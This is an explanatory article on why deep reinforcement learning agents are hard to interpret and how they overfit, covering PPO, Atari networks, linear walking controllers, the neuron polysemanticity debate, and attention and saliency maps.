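# Why deep reinforcement learning agents are hard to interpret and how they overfit their training environments

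## What a deep reinforcement learning agent is and what can be seen inside it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the actions. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games from the screen image and to move simulated robots, often very well. But a person can look up every number inside a trained network and still be unable to explain what it has learned. A network that does well in training also often fails when its surroundings change slightly.

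### Observation, action and reward

The agent is the part that learns and acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on seven Atari 2600 games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The observation was the screen, the actions were the game's legal moves (4 to 18, depending on the game), and the reward came from changes in the score. The agents received no description of balls, bricks or enemies.

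An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It usually assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities.

A reward can arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it. Training therefore aims at the discounted return, a sum of all the rewards still to come in which distant ones count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

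Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17, so the shorter route is slightly better. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward would count. The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will collect from its present situation. Like the policy, it is learned in training, and it can be wrong.

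### How training changes the weights

A network's weights are the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, and training changes them. One common training method is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The agent plays for a fixed number of steps with its current policy while the program records what happens. For each recorded action, the program estimates an advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome was than the value function had predicted. It then adjusts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable in the situations where they were taken, and actions with a negative advantage less probable. It also moves the value function's predictions towards the observed returns. The agent then plays again with the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

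The danger is a step that is too large, because one lucky batch of games could wreck a decent policy. PPO guards against this by maximising the average over the recorded steps of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the action's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones. The clip holds that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and the agent took a good action that had a probability of 0.20. Raising the probability to 0.24 improves the objective, and raising it further on the strength of the same batch gains nothing. The precaution matters a good deal. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clip and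 −0.39 without any.

### From a game picture to a move

*Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a network small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is the last four frames of a game, each converted to grayscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. It takes more than one frame because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving.

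The first layer is convolutional, meaning it applies the same small filters across the whole image. Each filter covers a patch of 8 by 8 pixels in all four frames, so it has 256 weights. The network multiplies each pixel value in the patch by its weight, adds up the products and sets the result to zero if it is negative. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. Each filter produces a 20 by 20 grid of outputs, called a channel, with high numbers where the patch resembles the pattern in the filter's weights. The layer has 16 filters and therefore 16 channels.

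A second convolutional layer applies 32 filters to these channels. Each filter covers a 4 by 4 patch of all 16 channels at a time, and together the filters produce 32 grids of 9 by 9 numbers. Filters at this depth can respond to combinations of patterns. In networks that classify photographs, researchers have found that early layers detect edges and deeper layers detect more complex shapes. Next, 256 units each take a weighted sum of all 2,592 numbers in the grids. The last layer computes one score per action from these units, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate output gives the value estimate.

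### A gray box

For a game with four actions, this network has about 677,000 weights, and each picture produces some 9,200 numbers in its hidden layers. Anyone with the file can print all of these values, or change one and run the game again. "Gray box" therefore describes the network better than "black box", which means that only the inputs and outputs are visible. Every part of the network is visible, but people only partly understand how it works.

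The reason is that the training procedure never refers to balls or walls. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that people specify how such models learn but not what they learn. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor made an early attempt to narrow this gap in *Graying the black box* (2016). They studied DQN, the type of network from the 2013 Atari work, which outputs an estimated return for each action instead of a probability. They let trained networks play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman and recorded the activities of the 512 units in the last hidden layer in 120,000 game states. They then used a method called t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a map, with states that had similar activities close together. They coloured the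 points by facts extracted from the game, such as the position of the paddle or the oxygen left in the submarine, and looked for patterns by eye.

In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side and then kept the ball bouncing above the bricks. The states in which it was digging formed their own clusters, and the agent stayed in them until the tunnel was finished. In Seaquest, players should rescue divers, but the agent's value estimate did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board, and the agent sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies. It scored about 5,000 points, while human experts reach about 100,000.

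These maps show that the network's activity differs between situations that people also tell apart, but not that the policy depends on those differences. Testing that would require changing the activity and checking whether the agent's play changes as predicted, which the mapping method doesn't do. The maps also reveal only patterns in the features that researchers chose to colour.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

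Whether such a map makes an agent interpretable depends on what "interpretable" means. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that papers used the term without defining it, and he distinguished several ideas behind it, three of which matter here.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. An agent can meet this standard when there are few situations and few actions, because it can store its estimated returns in a table. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) gives this as a simple case of a policy that users can understand by looking at it. A small linear policy, in which each action is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs, is also simulatable. The Atari network is not, because one move takes about three million multiplications,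 and a person doing one per second would need 34 days without sleep.

A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has its own meaning. People who look for a channel that responds to coins are hoping for this property. Lipton warns that such meanings can be fragile even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity. A linear model with thousands of inputs may also be harder to grasp as a whole than a compact neural network.

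The remaining idea is to explain the agent afterwards, which is called post hoc explanation. The maps of Zahavy and colleagues do this, as do saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Another option is to train a simple surrogate that imitates the agent, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes from learning a readable policy in the first place. Post hoc explanations work on any network and don't reduce the agent's performance, but they can be plausible and false. Lipton cites a system in which a second model learned to describe an agent's strategy by copying human players' explanations, and nothing in that training tied the words to what the agent computed. Saliency maps are also limited because each one holds for only one input and may look very different after a single pixel changes.

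The vocabulary remains unsettled. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by simulatability and decomposability and calls interpretability an ill-defined concept. Lipton advised anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in which sense, and that seems a sound rule for agents too.

### Overfitting and the generalisation gap

The 2016 saliency maps also hinted at overfitting. Breakout has two screens of bricks worth 448 points each, and the second differs from the first only in the score displayed. The best agents of the time scored about 450. The maps showed that the value estimates depended on the pixels of the score, and Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to rely on those digits and so could not apply what it had learned to the second screen. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels to test this.

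Overfitting is the general name for this. An overfitted agent does well on its training levels through details that do not hold on others, where a level is one particular layout of an environment, such as one maze. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual measure, the generalisation gap:

$$\text{gap} = \text{average return on training levels} - \text{average return on test levels}$$

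An agent that averages 9 points on its training levels and 6 on new ones has a gap of 3. The gap means little by itself, because an agent that presses buttons at random does equally badly on both sets of levels and has a gap of about zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap alongside the test score.

In most of machine learning, researchers routinely train a system, such as one that labels photographs, on one part of a fixed data set and test it on another. In reinforcement learning, however, the most common benchmarks used the same environments for training and testing, as Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) noted in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's plain-language account of the same work, also titled *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened this to testing on the training set. Because these benchmarks did not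 reveal the gap between performance in training and in new environments, researchers had little reason to use the standard remedies for overfitting, and few did.

Reinforcement learning also lacks a fixed data set, because the agent's own behaviour determines what it learns from. Mnih and colleagues point out that if going left currently looks best, most of the next training data will come from the left-hand side, and that this changes when the agent starts to prefer going right. They smoothed these swings by storing the last million frames and training on random samples from them, but this cannot supply data about places the agent never went. An agent may therefore be untrained in parts of levels it has mastered, so *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates the states that an agent's own policy visits from those it could reach by acting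 differently and those it could never reach. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found in its experiments that more effective exploration of the training environments also improved agents' performance in new ones.

### Three kinds of test

The mildest test uses new levels from the same generator. Many environments build each level automatically from a random number called a seed, which is known as procedural generation. Researchers can then train an agent on some seeds and keep the rest for testing. In Procgen, a suite of such games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range. CoinRun, a platform game built by Cobbe and colleagues, works the same way. These tests are normally zero-shot, meaning that the agent gets no further training before it is scored. The layouts are new to the agent, but the rules and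 kinds of obstacle are the same as in training.

A harder test changes the environment itself, such as its colours, camera angle or rules. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports such tests on 17 Atari games. The agents trained for 200 million frames on the original games only and then played modified versions. A drop in score does not by itself show overfitting, because the modified game may simply be more difficult.

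Researchers can also change one feature of the environment so that a cue that used to go with the reward no longer does. Such a cue is a shortcut if it predicts reward in training but isn't what the task is about. In a medical example that Lipton retells, a model trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the records because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same records would have confirmed its rule. Similarly, an agent that follows a shortcut can show no generalisation gap on new levels if the generator puts the cue in those levels too.

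## A linear walking controller compared with an image-reading network

Some of the most interpretable reinforcement learning agents control simulated walking robots. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) looked for the simplest method that could solve the field's standard tests of robot movement. They used linear policies, rather than neural networks, to turn sensor readings into motor commands.

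### Training a walker by random search

For a robot with $n$ inputs and $p$ motors, a linear policy is a table of $p \times n$ weights. Training starts with every weight at zero. The program draws a random table $\delta$ of the same size and runs the robot twice, once with a little of $\delta$ added to the weights and once with the same amount subtracted. If the run with the addition earns more reward, the program moves the weights towards $\delta$. If it earns less, the program moves them the other way. In practice it tries many random tables before each update:

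$$M \leftarrow M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\left(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\right)\delta_k$$

Here $M$ is the table of weights, $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the total rewards from the two runs with random table $\delta_k$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. The sum includes only the $b$ random tables whose better run scored highest, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of the rewards from those runs. Unlike PPO, random search tries different weights instead of different actions. It uses only the total reward of each run, so it needs no value function.

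The table below gives the size of each policy and the best average reward that Mania and colleagues obtained. OpenAI Gym, the software library that supplies the robots, fixes the number of inputs and motors.

| Robot | Inputs | Motors | Weights | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | 16 | 365 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 33 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | 102 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | 102 | 11,389 |
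| Ant | 111 | 8 | 888 | 5,146 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 6,392 | 11,600 |

Each robot has its own reward function, so scores are not comparable across rows. The Humanoid earns 5 points for every step it stays upright. A policy that stands still for 1,000 steps therefore gets nearly 5,000, while a score of 11,600 requires walking.

These are also the best results from any training setting, and comparisons after a fixed number of training steps are more mixed. After a million steps, the linear policy averaged 3,047 points on Hopper, against about 2,300 for neural networks trained with PPO. On Walker2d, the networks scored about 3,500 and the linear policy 894. On HalfCheetah, another neural-network method, soft actor-critic, reached about 11,500 after ten million steps, and the linear policy reached 5,024. Still, by 2018 these benchmarks had shown that walking did not require a neural network.

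### What a weight tells the reader

Take an invented robot with one motor at the hip and two inputs. One input is how far the body leans forward, in radians, and the other is how fast the lean is growing, in radians per second. Suppose training produces this policy:

$$\text{command} = -2 \times \text{lean} - 0.5 \times \text{lean speed}$$

With a lean of 0.1 radians and a lean speed of 0.4, the command is −0.4, which pushes the body back. Because the weight on lean is −2, an extra 0.1 radians of lean changes the command by −0.2 at any angle and speed. The weight therefore fully describes how lean affects the command, and a reader who edits it can predict the new command.

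How much lean and lean speed affect the command depends on how much each varies, as well as on its weight. Lean has four times the weight of lean speed, but if the lean stays within 0.1 radians of upright while the lean speed reaches 2, lean contributes at most 0.2 to the command and lean speed up to 1. Mania and colleagues had a similar problem in training, so they subtracted each input's running average and divided by its standard deviation. Without this step, they could not train the Humanoid. It also puts the weights on a common scale, which makes them easier to compare.

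Fully understanding how the controller computes each command is not enough to understand the walk, because each command moves the body, which changes the next inputs, and the gait comes out of this loop. When Mania and colleagues trained the Humanoid from 100 different random seeds, some policies hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and some moved in a swirling motion. Each policy was a table of 6,392 weights, and it is hard to see how a reader could tell from the weights which one hopped and which one walked backwards without running the simulator. The inputs are also harder to interpret than "lean" and "lean speed", since many of the Humanoid's 376 inputs describe the inertia of its body parts and the forces on them.

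A single command is simulatable in Lipton's sense, because a person doing one multiplication per second could compute it in under two hours. This does not mean that anyone could hold the whole table in mind.

### Counting the weights of a CoinRun network

By contrast, a network trained on the platform game CoinRun takes in one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Five convolutional layers process the image, and three fully connected layers turn the result into nine action scores and a value estimate.

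| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 7 × 7 × 3 colours × 16 filters | 2,352 |
| Convolution 2 | 5 × 5 × 16 channels × 32 filters | 12,800 |
| Convolutions 3, 4 and 5 | 3 × (5 × 5 × 32 × 32) | 76,800 |
| Fully connected, 256 units | 4 × 4 × 32 × 256 | 131,072 |
| Fully connected, 512 units | 256 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Outputs | 512 × 10 | 5,120 |
| Total | | 359,216 |

The count is based on the assumption that the convolutions pad the image's edges to keep its width and height. Four pooling steps, which merge neighbouring outputs, each halve the image's width, reducing it from 64 pixels to 4. If every filter and unit also has an adjustable constant, the total is 360,138.

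That is about 56 times as many weights as the Humanoid policy has. Because the network reuses its filters across the image, one move takes about 57 million multiplications, which would take nearly two years at one per second. The CoinRun weights are also a different kind of table from the Humanoid policy's, so understanding them would take more than extra patience.

The difference comes from the rule that sets negative sums to zero, which researchers call relu, short for rectified linear unit. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show what it does:

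$$f = 2\,\text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) - \text{relu}(x_1)$$

Suppose $x_1$ is 0.5 and $x_2$ is 0. The sum in the first unit is −0.5, so that unit outputs zero, and $f$ is −0.5. Raising $x_1$ to 0.6 lowers $f$ to −0.6. Now suppose $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ is 0.5 again. The first unit outputs 0.5 and $f$ is 0.5. Raising $x_1$ to 0.6 raises $f$ to 0.6. Here the value of $x_2$ determines whether raising $x_1$ raises or lowers $f$, even though the weights stay the same.

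So whether $x_1$ raises or lowers the output depends on $x_2$. Averaging over $x_2$ can hide the effect. If $x_2$ is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the average effect of a small change at $x_1 = 0.5$ is zero, and a reader might conclude that $x_1$ is irrelevant. In the CoinRun network, each of the 768 hidden units in the fully connected layers can be on or off in this way, as can every position in every convolutional channel.

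Stacking layers makes individual weights even harder to interpret. A weight in the fourth convolution multiplies the output of a channel in the third, so it means little until we know what that channel responds to. That channel's filter has 800 weights, which in turn multiply the outputs of the second convolution.

The network may also spread a feature over several channels. Suppose a coin raises channel 3 by 2 and channel 11 by 1, while a saw raises channel 3 by 1 and channel 11 by 2. Each channel responds to both objects, but a later layer can detect the coin by computing twice channel 3 minus channel 11, which gives 3 for a coin and 0 for a saw. Similarly, one feature in the real network responded both to coins and to a marker of the agent's speed in the corner of the screen.

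### Do units really mix unrelated roles?

Researchers now disagree about how common such mixed units are. They often call the units neurons, and they call a neuron polysemantic if it has several apparently unrelated roles. Anthropic (2023) stated the standard view that many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs, so the neuron is not a natural unit for people to study. In the usual example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

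The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons represents several features with the same neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as arrows on a plane, 120 degrees apart, with one neuron recording each arrow's horizontal position and the other its vertical position. When only one feature is present, a later unit that measures along its arrow gets 1, while units that measure along the other two arrows get −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. The scheme fails when all three features occur together, because the arrows cancel out. It therefore suits features that seldom occur together, whether or not they are related. If networks do this, researchers have to separate the features before studying them, often by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, that re-expresses the neurons' activity as a longer list of features with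 only a few active at a time.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that superposition, a view Cammarata had helped to establish, was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape shared by pointed faces and car fronts, and blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's late layers on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. In a version of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, Cammarata counts 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons as easy to interpret, where researchers had once found almost none.

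The essay extends the claim to language models. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes its preliminary estimates for Qwen3-32B, an open model. The estimates count the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity as separate "poles", so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative has two poles, each with one main function. About 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata explains the remaining oddities by saying that neurons grow offshoots. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy".

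*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) gives partial support using a different approach. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. In one of their examples, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the Gospel writer John. A list of the texts that activate this neuron would look like a strange mixture, but its output is the same in both contexts.

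Evidence from language models also suggests that neurons are a workable unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons describe its activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. If this result holds up, researchers can sometimes study a model's neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder.

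The objections are partly about what should count as one role. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and still finds several of its examples polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The cat-and-car neuron shows why the definition matters. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reported that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share a V shape. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers the corner of a pool table, but someone who knows only that the neuron is active still can't tell which of these is in the picture.

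The headline numbers should also be compared with care. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in 2023. Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. Because the model is the same, the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. The 90% figure comes from a different model, and thezvi warns that it is not directly comparable with the 1.7%.

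A model's decisions can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describe neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. They measured this on a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by keeping the most active neurons and setting the others to zero. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same small loss of accuracy. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. In Lipton's terms, larger models may become more decomposable but less simulatable.

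The evidence so far supports the standard view's observation that single neurons fire on inputs that look unrelated. But its conclusion that studying them is therefore hopeless looks much weaker than it did in 2023. It is unclear how far this applies to game-playing agents, because InceptionV1 classifies photographs and the other models here produce text. Cammarata thinks bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. If so, a CoinRun network with at most 32 channels per convolutional layer might be harder to interpret than a language model with billions of weights.

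### Linear but unreadable

The walking policies differ from the convolutional network in two ways, since they are linear and their inputs have names. A linear policy that played CoinRun directly from the pixels would separate these two differences. It would have 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 inputs and nine actions, which makes 110,592 weights, less than a third of the convolutional network's total.

Each weight would have a fixed effect, as in the hip example. A reader could say that each extra unit of red in the pixel at row 20, column 31 always raises the score for jumping by 0.003. That statement would be true but almost useless, because the pixel may show part of a coin in one frame and a piece of wall in the next. The policy would probably also play badly, since a weighted sum adds each pixel's contribution separately and cannot react only when several pixels form a pattern.

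Linearity makes the effect of an input easy to read, but this helps only if the input means something. The Humanoid policy is partly interpretable because every input has a definition, but it has too many inputs for anyone to keep track of.

### Readable but brittle

A readable policy can also fail outside the conditions of its training. The weights rule this out in one setting, when the controlled system is also linear. Mania and colleagues also tried random search on such a system, whose state is just three numbers. Without control, each step multiplies three combinations of these numbers by 1.024, 1.01 and 0.996 respectively. Because the first two factors are greater than 1, disturbances grow and the state drifts away from zero.

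Suppose a controller adds −0.1 times each number's current value to that number. The factors become 0.924, 0.91 and 0.896. All are below one, so any disturbance shrinks towards zero, however large it is and wherever the system starts. Here a reader can derive a guarantee about behaviour from the weights without running anything.

There is no such guarantee for walking robots, because the forces on the body change abruptly when a foot hits the ground. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained linear policies for these robots and examined what happens away from the usual starting position. They found that the standard training and testing conditions were narrow and prone to overfitting. The policies worked close to the movement they had learned but worked poorly elsewhere. Policies trained from more varied starting states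 could recover from large pushes.

Being able to read an agent's policy is not enough to trust it. The narrowly trained policies were as linear as the broadly trained ones, and a person could work through either by hand. The narrowly trained ones overfit because they were trained on a smaller range of situations. Having few weights did not prevent this, and the overfitting was not visible in the policy's form.

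Mania and colleagues found similar problems in their later experiments. Late in training, small changes to the Humanoid's weights could make it fall early. With 100 random seeds per robot, random search succeeded about 70% of the time on most robots but only 20% on Walker2d, which had one of the highest scores in the table. They also worried that researchers as a group might be overfitting to this small set of tests, since new ones are hard to generate. They recommended tuning a method on some problems and evaluating it on others.

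### The case for building readable models

One response to the difficulty of interpreting large networks is to avoid using them. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). Rudin criticizes post hoc explanations of opaque models, arguing that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model somewhere, and users may not know where.

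Rudin also disputes that opaque models are more accurate. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used. The walking robots are another example. For several years researchers used neural networks on tasks that a table of weights could have handled, and few of them had checked whether one would work.

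However, Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data whose columns already mean something, such as age, number of offences or joint angles. Pixels don't have such meanings, so something, usually a neural network, has to find the coins and saws in a picture before anyone can write a short rule about them. For images, Rudin proposes building the network so that it compares parts of a picture with stored examples that people can look at. Some Atari agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the screen.

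Both designs make the final decision easier to follow, which seems quite valuable for high-stakes uses. They also move some of the uncertainty to an earlier stage. If the object finder misses a saw, a clear rule about saws will not apply, and if the designers left an object off the list, no rule can cover it. Another approach, weight-sparse training, keeps the pixels as input but changes how the network is trained. Barez and colleagues include it among the methods for making networks interpretable by design. It leaves most of a network's weights at zero, so each unit has fewer connections to trace.

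## Atari agents with attention and the heat maps drawn from them

Attention is another way to give an image-processing network a part that people can inspect. An attention layer gives each position in an image a weight and passes on the weighted sum of the contents. Researchers can draw the weights over the image as a heat map, and they say the agent "attends" to the bright areas. Mott, Zoran and colleagues built such an agent for 57 Atari games in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019). Everything the agent used from the current frame had to pass through the attention layer, so they expected the maps to show what it based its decisions on.

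### From the screen to a move

The input is one colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels. Two ordinary convolutional layers and a third with a memory of earlier frames turn it into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, with 128 numbers at each. Eight of these numbers form the position's key, which the network uses to find it, and the other 120 form its content. The network appends the same 64 numbers to both the key and the content to encode the position's location on the screen.

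The choice of action falls to an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at every step. From its memory of the previous step, the LSTM computes four queries, each a list of 72 numbers, as long as a key. The network compares a query $q$ with the key $K_{ij}$ at row $i$ and column $j$ by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the 540 scores into weights that add up to one:

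$$s_{ij} = \sum_l q_l K_{ijl} \qquad\qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'} e^{s_{i'j'}}}$$

If there were only three positions, with scores of 4, 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The answer to the query is the weighted sum of the contents $V_{ij}$:

$$a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

Each of the four queries produces its own heat map and its own answer of 184 numbers, so the attention layer reduces 99,360 numbers to 736. The four answers go to the LSTM together with the queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and the LSTM's output gives the action probabilities and the value estimate.

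The queries come from memory and do not depend on the current frame, so the agent can search for different things at different moments. This improved its median score on seven games to 541%, from 275% with fixed queries, on a scale where random play gets 0% and a human player 100%. Across all 57 games, the agent's median was 407%, against 285% for a deeper network without attention. The results varied a lot between games, and on Chopper Command the attention agent got 12% while the deeper network got 5,885%.

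### What the maps seemed to show

The heat maps were usually brightest on the player's own figure, enemies, power-ups and the score. In Ms Pacman and Alien, the bright areas ran along the corridors ahead of the player, which Mott and colleagues interpreted as the agent scanning possible routes for ghosts. In Space Invaders, two bright spots, which they called trip wires, stayed on either side of the ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one.

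Each query can be separated into a part that matches content and a part that matches location. In the racing game Enduro, one query first scanned the horizon and then followed approaching cars by their content. Another stayed on the area in front of the player's car, regardless of what was there.

In one of two tests that went beyond inspecting the heat maps, researchers pasted a fish into the Seaquest picture at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent attended to it, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish existed only in the pixels, the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent reacts to fish and had not just memorised a sequence of moves. But the test changed the picture, not the attention weights, so it cannot show which bright spot on the heat map led to the shot.

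In the other test, Mott and colleagues set every weight below a tenth of the map's highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. The agent scored about as well as before in the four games they tried, which is decent evidence that it did not need the map's darkest areas.

### Blurring the picture instead

A perturbation saliency map works on networks without attention, because it changes the input and measures what happens to the output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small spot of the current frame, ran the network again and compared the action scores before and after:

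$$S_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I) - u(I_{ij}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I$ is the frame, $I_{ij}$ is the same frame with a blur centred on pixel $(i,j)$, and $u$ is the list of action scores before the softmax. The calculation was repeated at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurs for an 80 by 80 frame. A second map used the value estimate instead of the action scores.

Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball lowers the first to 1. The saliency there is 0.5. A blur that raised all three scores by 1 would get 1.5, even though the softmax probabilities would not change. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out a similar ambiguity in agents that output an estimated return for each action, because each estimate reflects both how good the game state is and how good the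 action is. They compared five perturbation methods on four games and found that the best choice depended on the situation.

The maps changed how Greydanus and colleagues understood their agents. Their Pong agent beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they had thought it lured the opponent down and then aimed high. The map showed saliency on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the ball, so they concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. A different Pong agent relied on the opponent's paddle. In Ms Pacman, a weak agent's map showed no saliency on the ghosts, so they checked the rewards and found that being caught carried no penalty.

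"Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents" also tested saliency maps on agents trained to rely on a known cue. The researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained new agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hint pixels. The two groups looked alike in play, but the saliency maps showed that the agents given real hints were sensitive to them. Of 31 students who watched a pair of agents play Breakout, 36% picked the control agent as the more robust one from the video alone, and 58% did so once they also saw the maps.

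The hint-pixel test shows that a blur map can find a cue that decides the agent's action. But the researchers already knew what the hints were for, so the test doesn't show that people can work out from such a map how a paddle or a ghost affects an agent's choices.

### A bright spot is not a reason

An attention weight tells us how much of a position's content the network passes on, but not what later layers do with it. Suppose one position has a weight of 0.9 and another has 0.1. Later layers turn the first content into an effect of 0.1 on the score for moving left, and the second into an effect of 3. The contributions are:

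$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 3 = 0.30$$

The dim position matters more than three times as much as the bright one. Even the cut-off test of Mott and colleagues would not remove the dim position, because its value of 0.1 is just over a tenth of the bright position's 0.9.

The map also doesn't show how the agent responds to what it attends to. A bright spot on a ghost could appear whether the agent is fleeing the ghost or chasing it, and in Ms Pacman the right choice depends on whether the ghost is currently vulnerable. Some of the agent's information never appears on the map, because the LSTM has its own memory and receives the last action and reward directly.

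Blur maps avoid the problem with the weights because they measure an effect on the output, but they can miss things that affect a decision. If an agent brakes when it sees either of two cars and both are in view, blurring one changes nothing, so neither looks important. Mott and colleagues add that such maps cannot reveal a decision based on something missing from the frame. A blurred patch is also an unusual input, so the network's response to it may be a poor guide to how it plays normally.

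### Bright spots in the wrong place

It is also unclear where on the screen to draw an attention map. Each position in the agent's grid corresponds to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but its content depends on a patch of 20 by 20 pixels after the first two convolutional layers and 36 by 36 after the third, which is about twenty times the area of the square. The pixels that mattered could be anywhere in that larger patch, and the third layer's memory can bring in information from further away.

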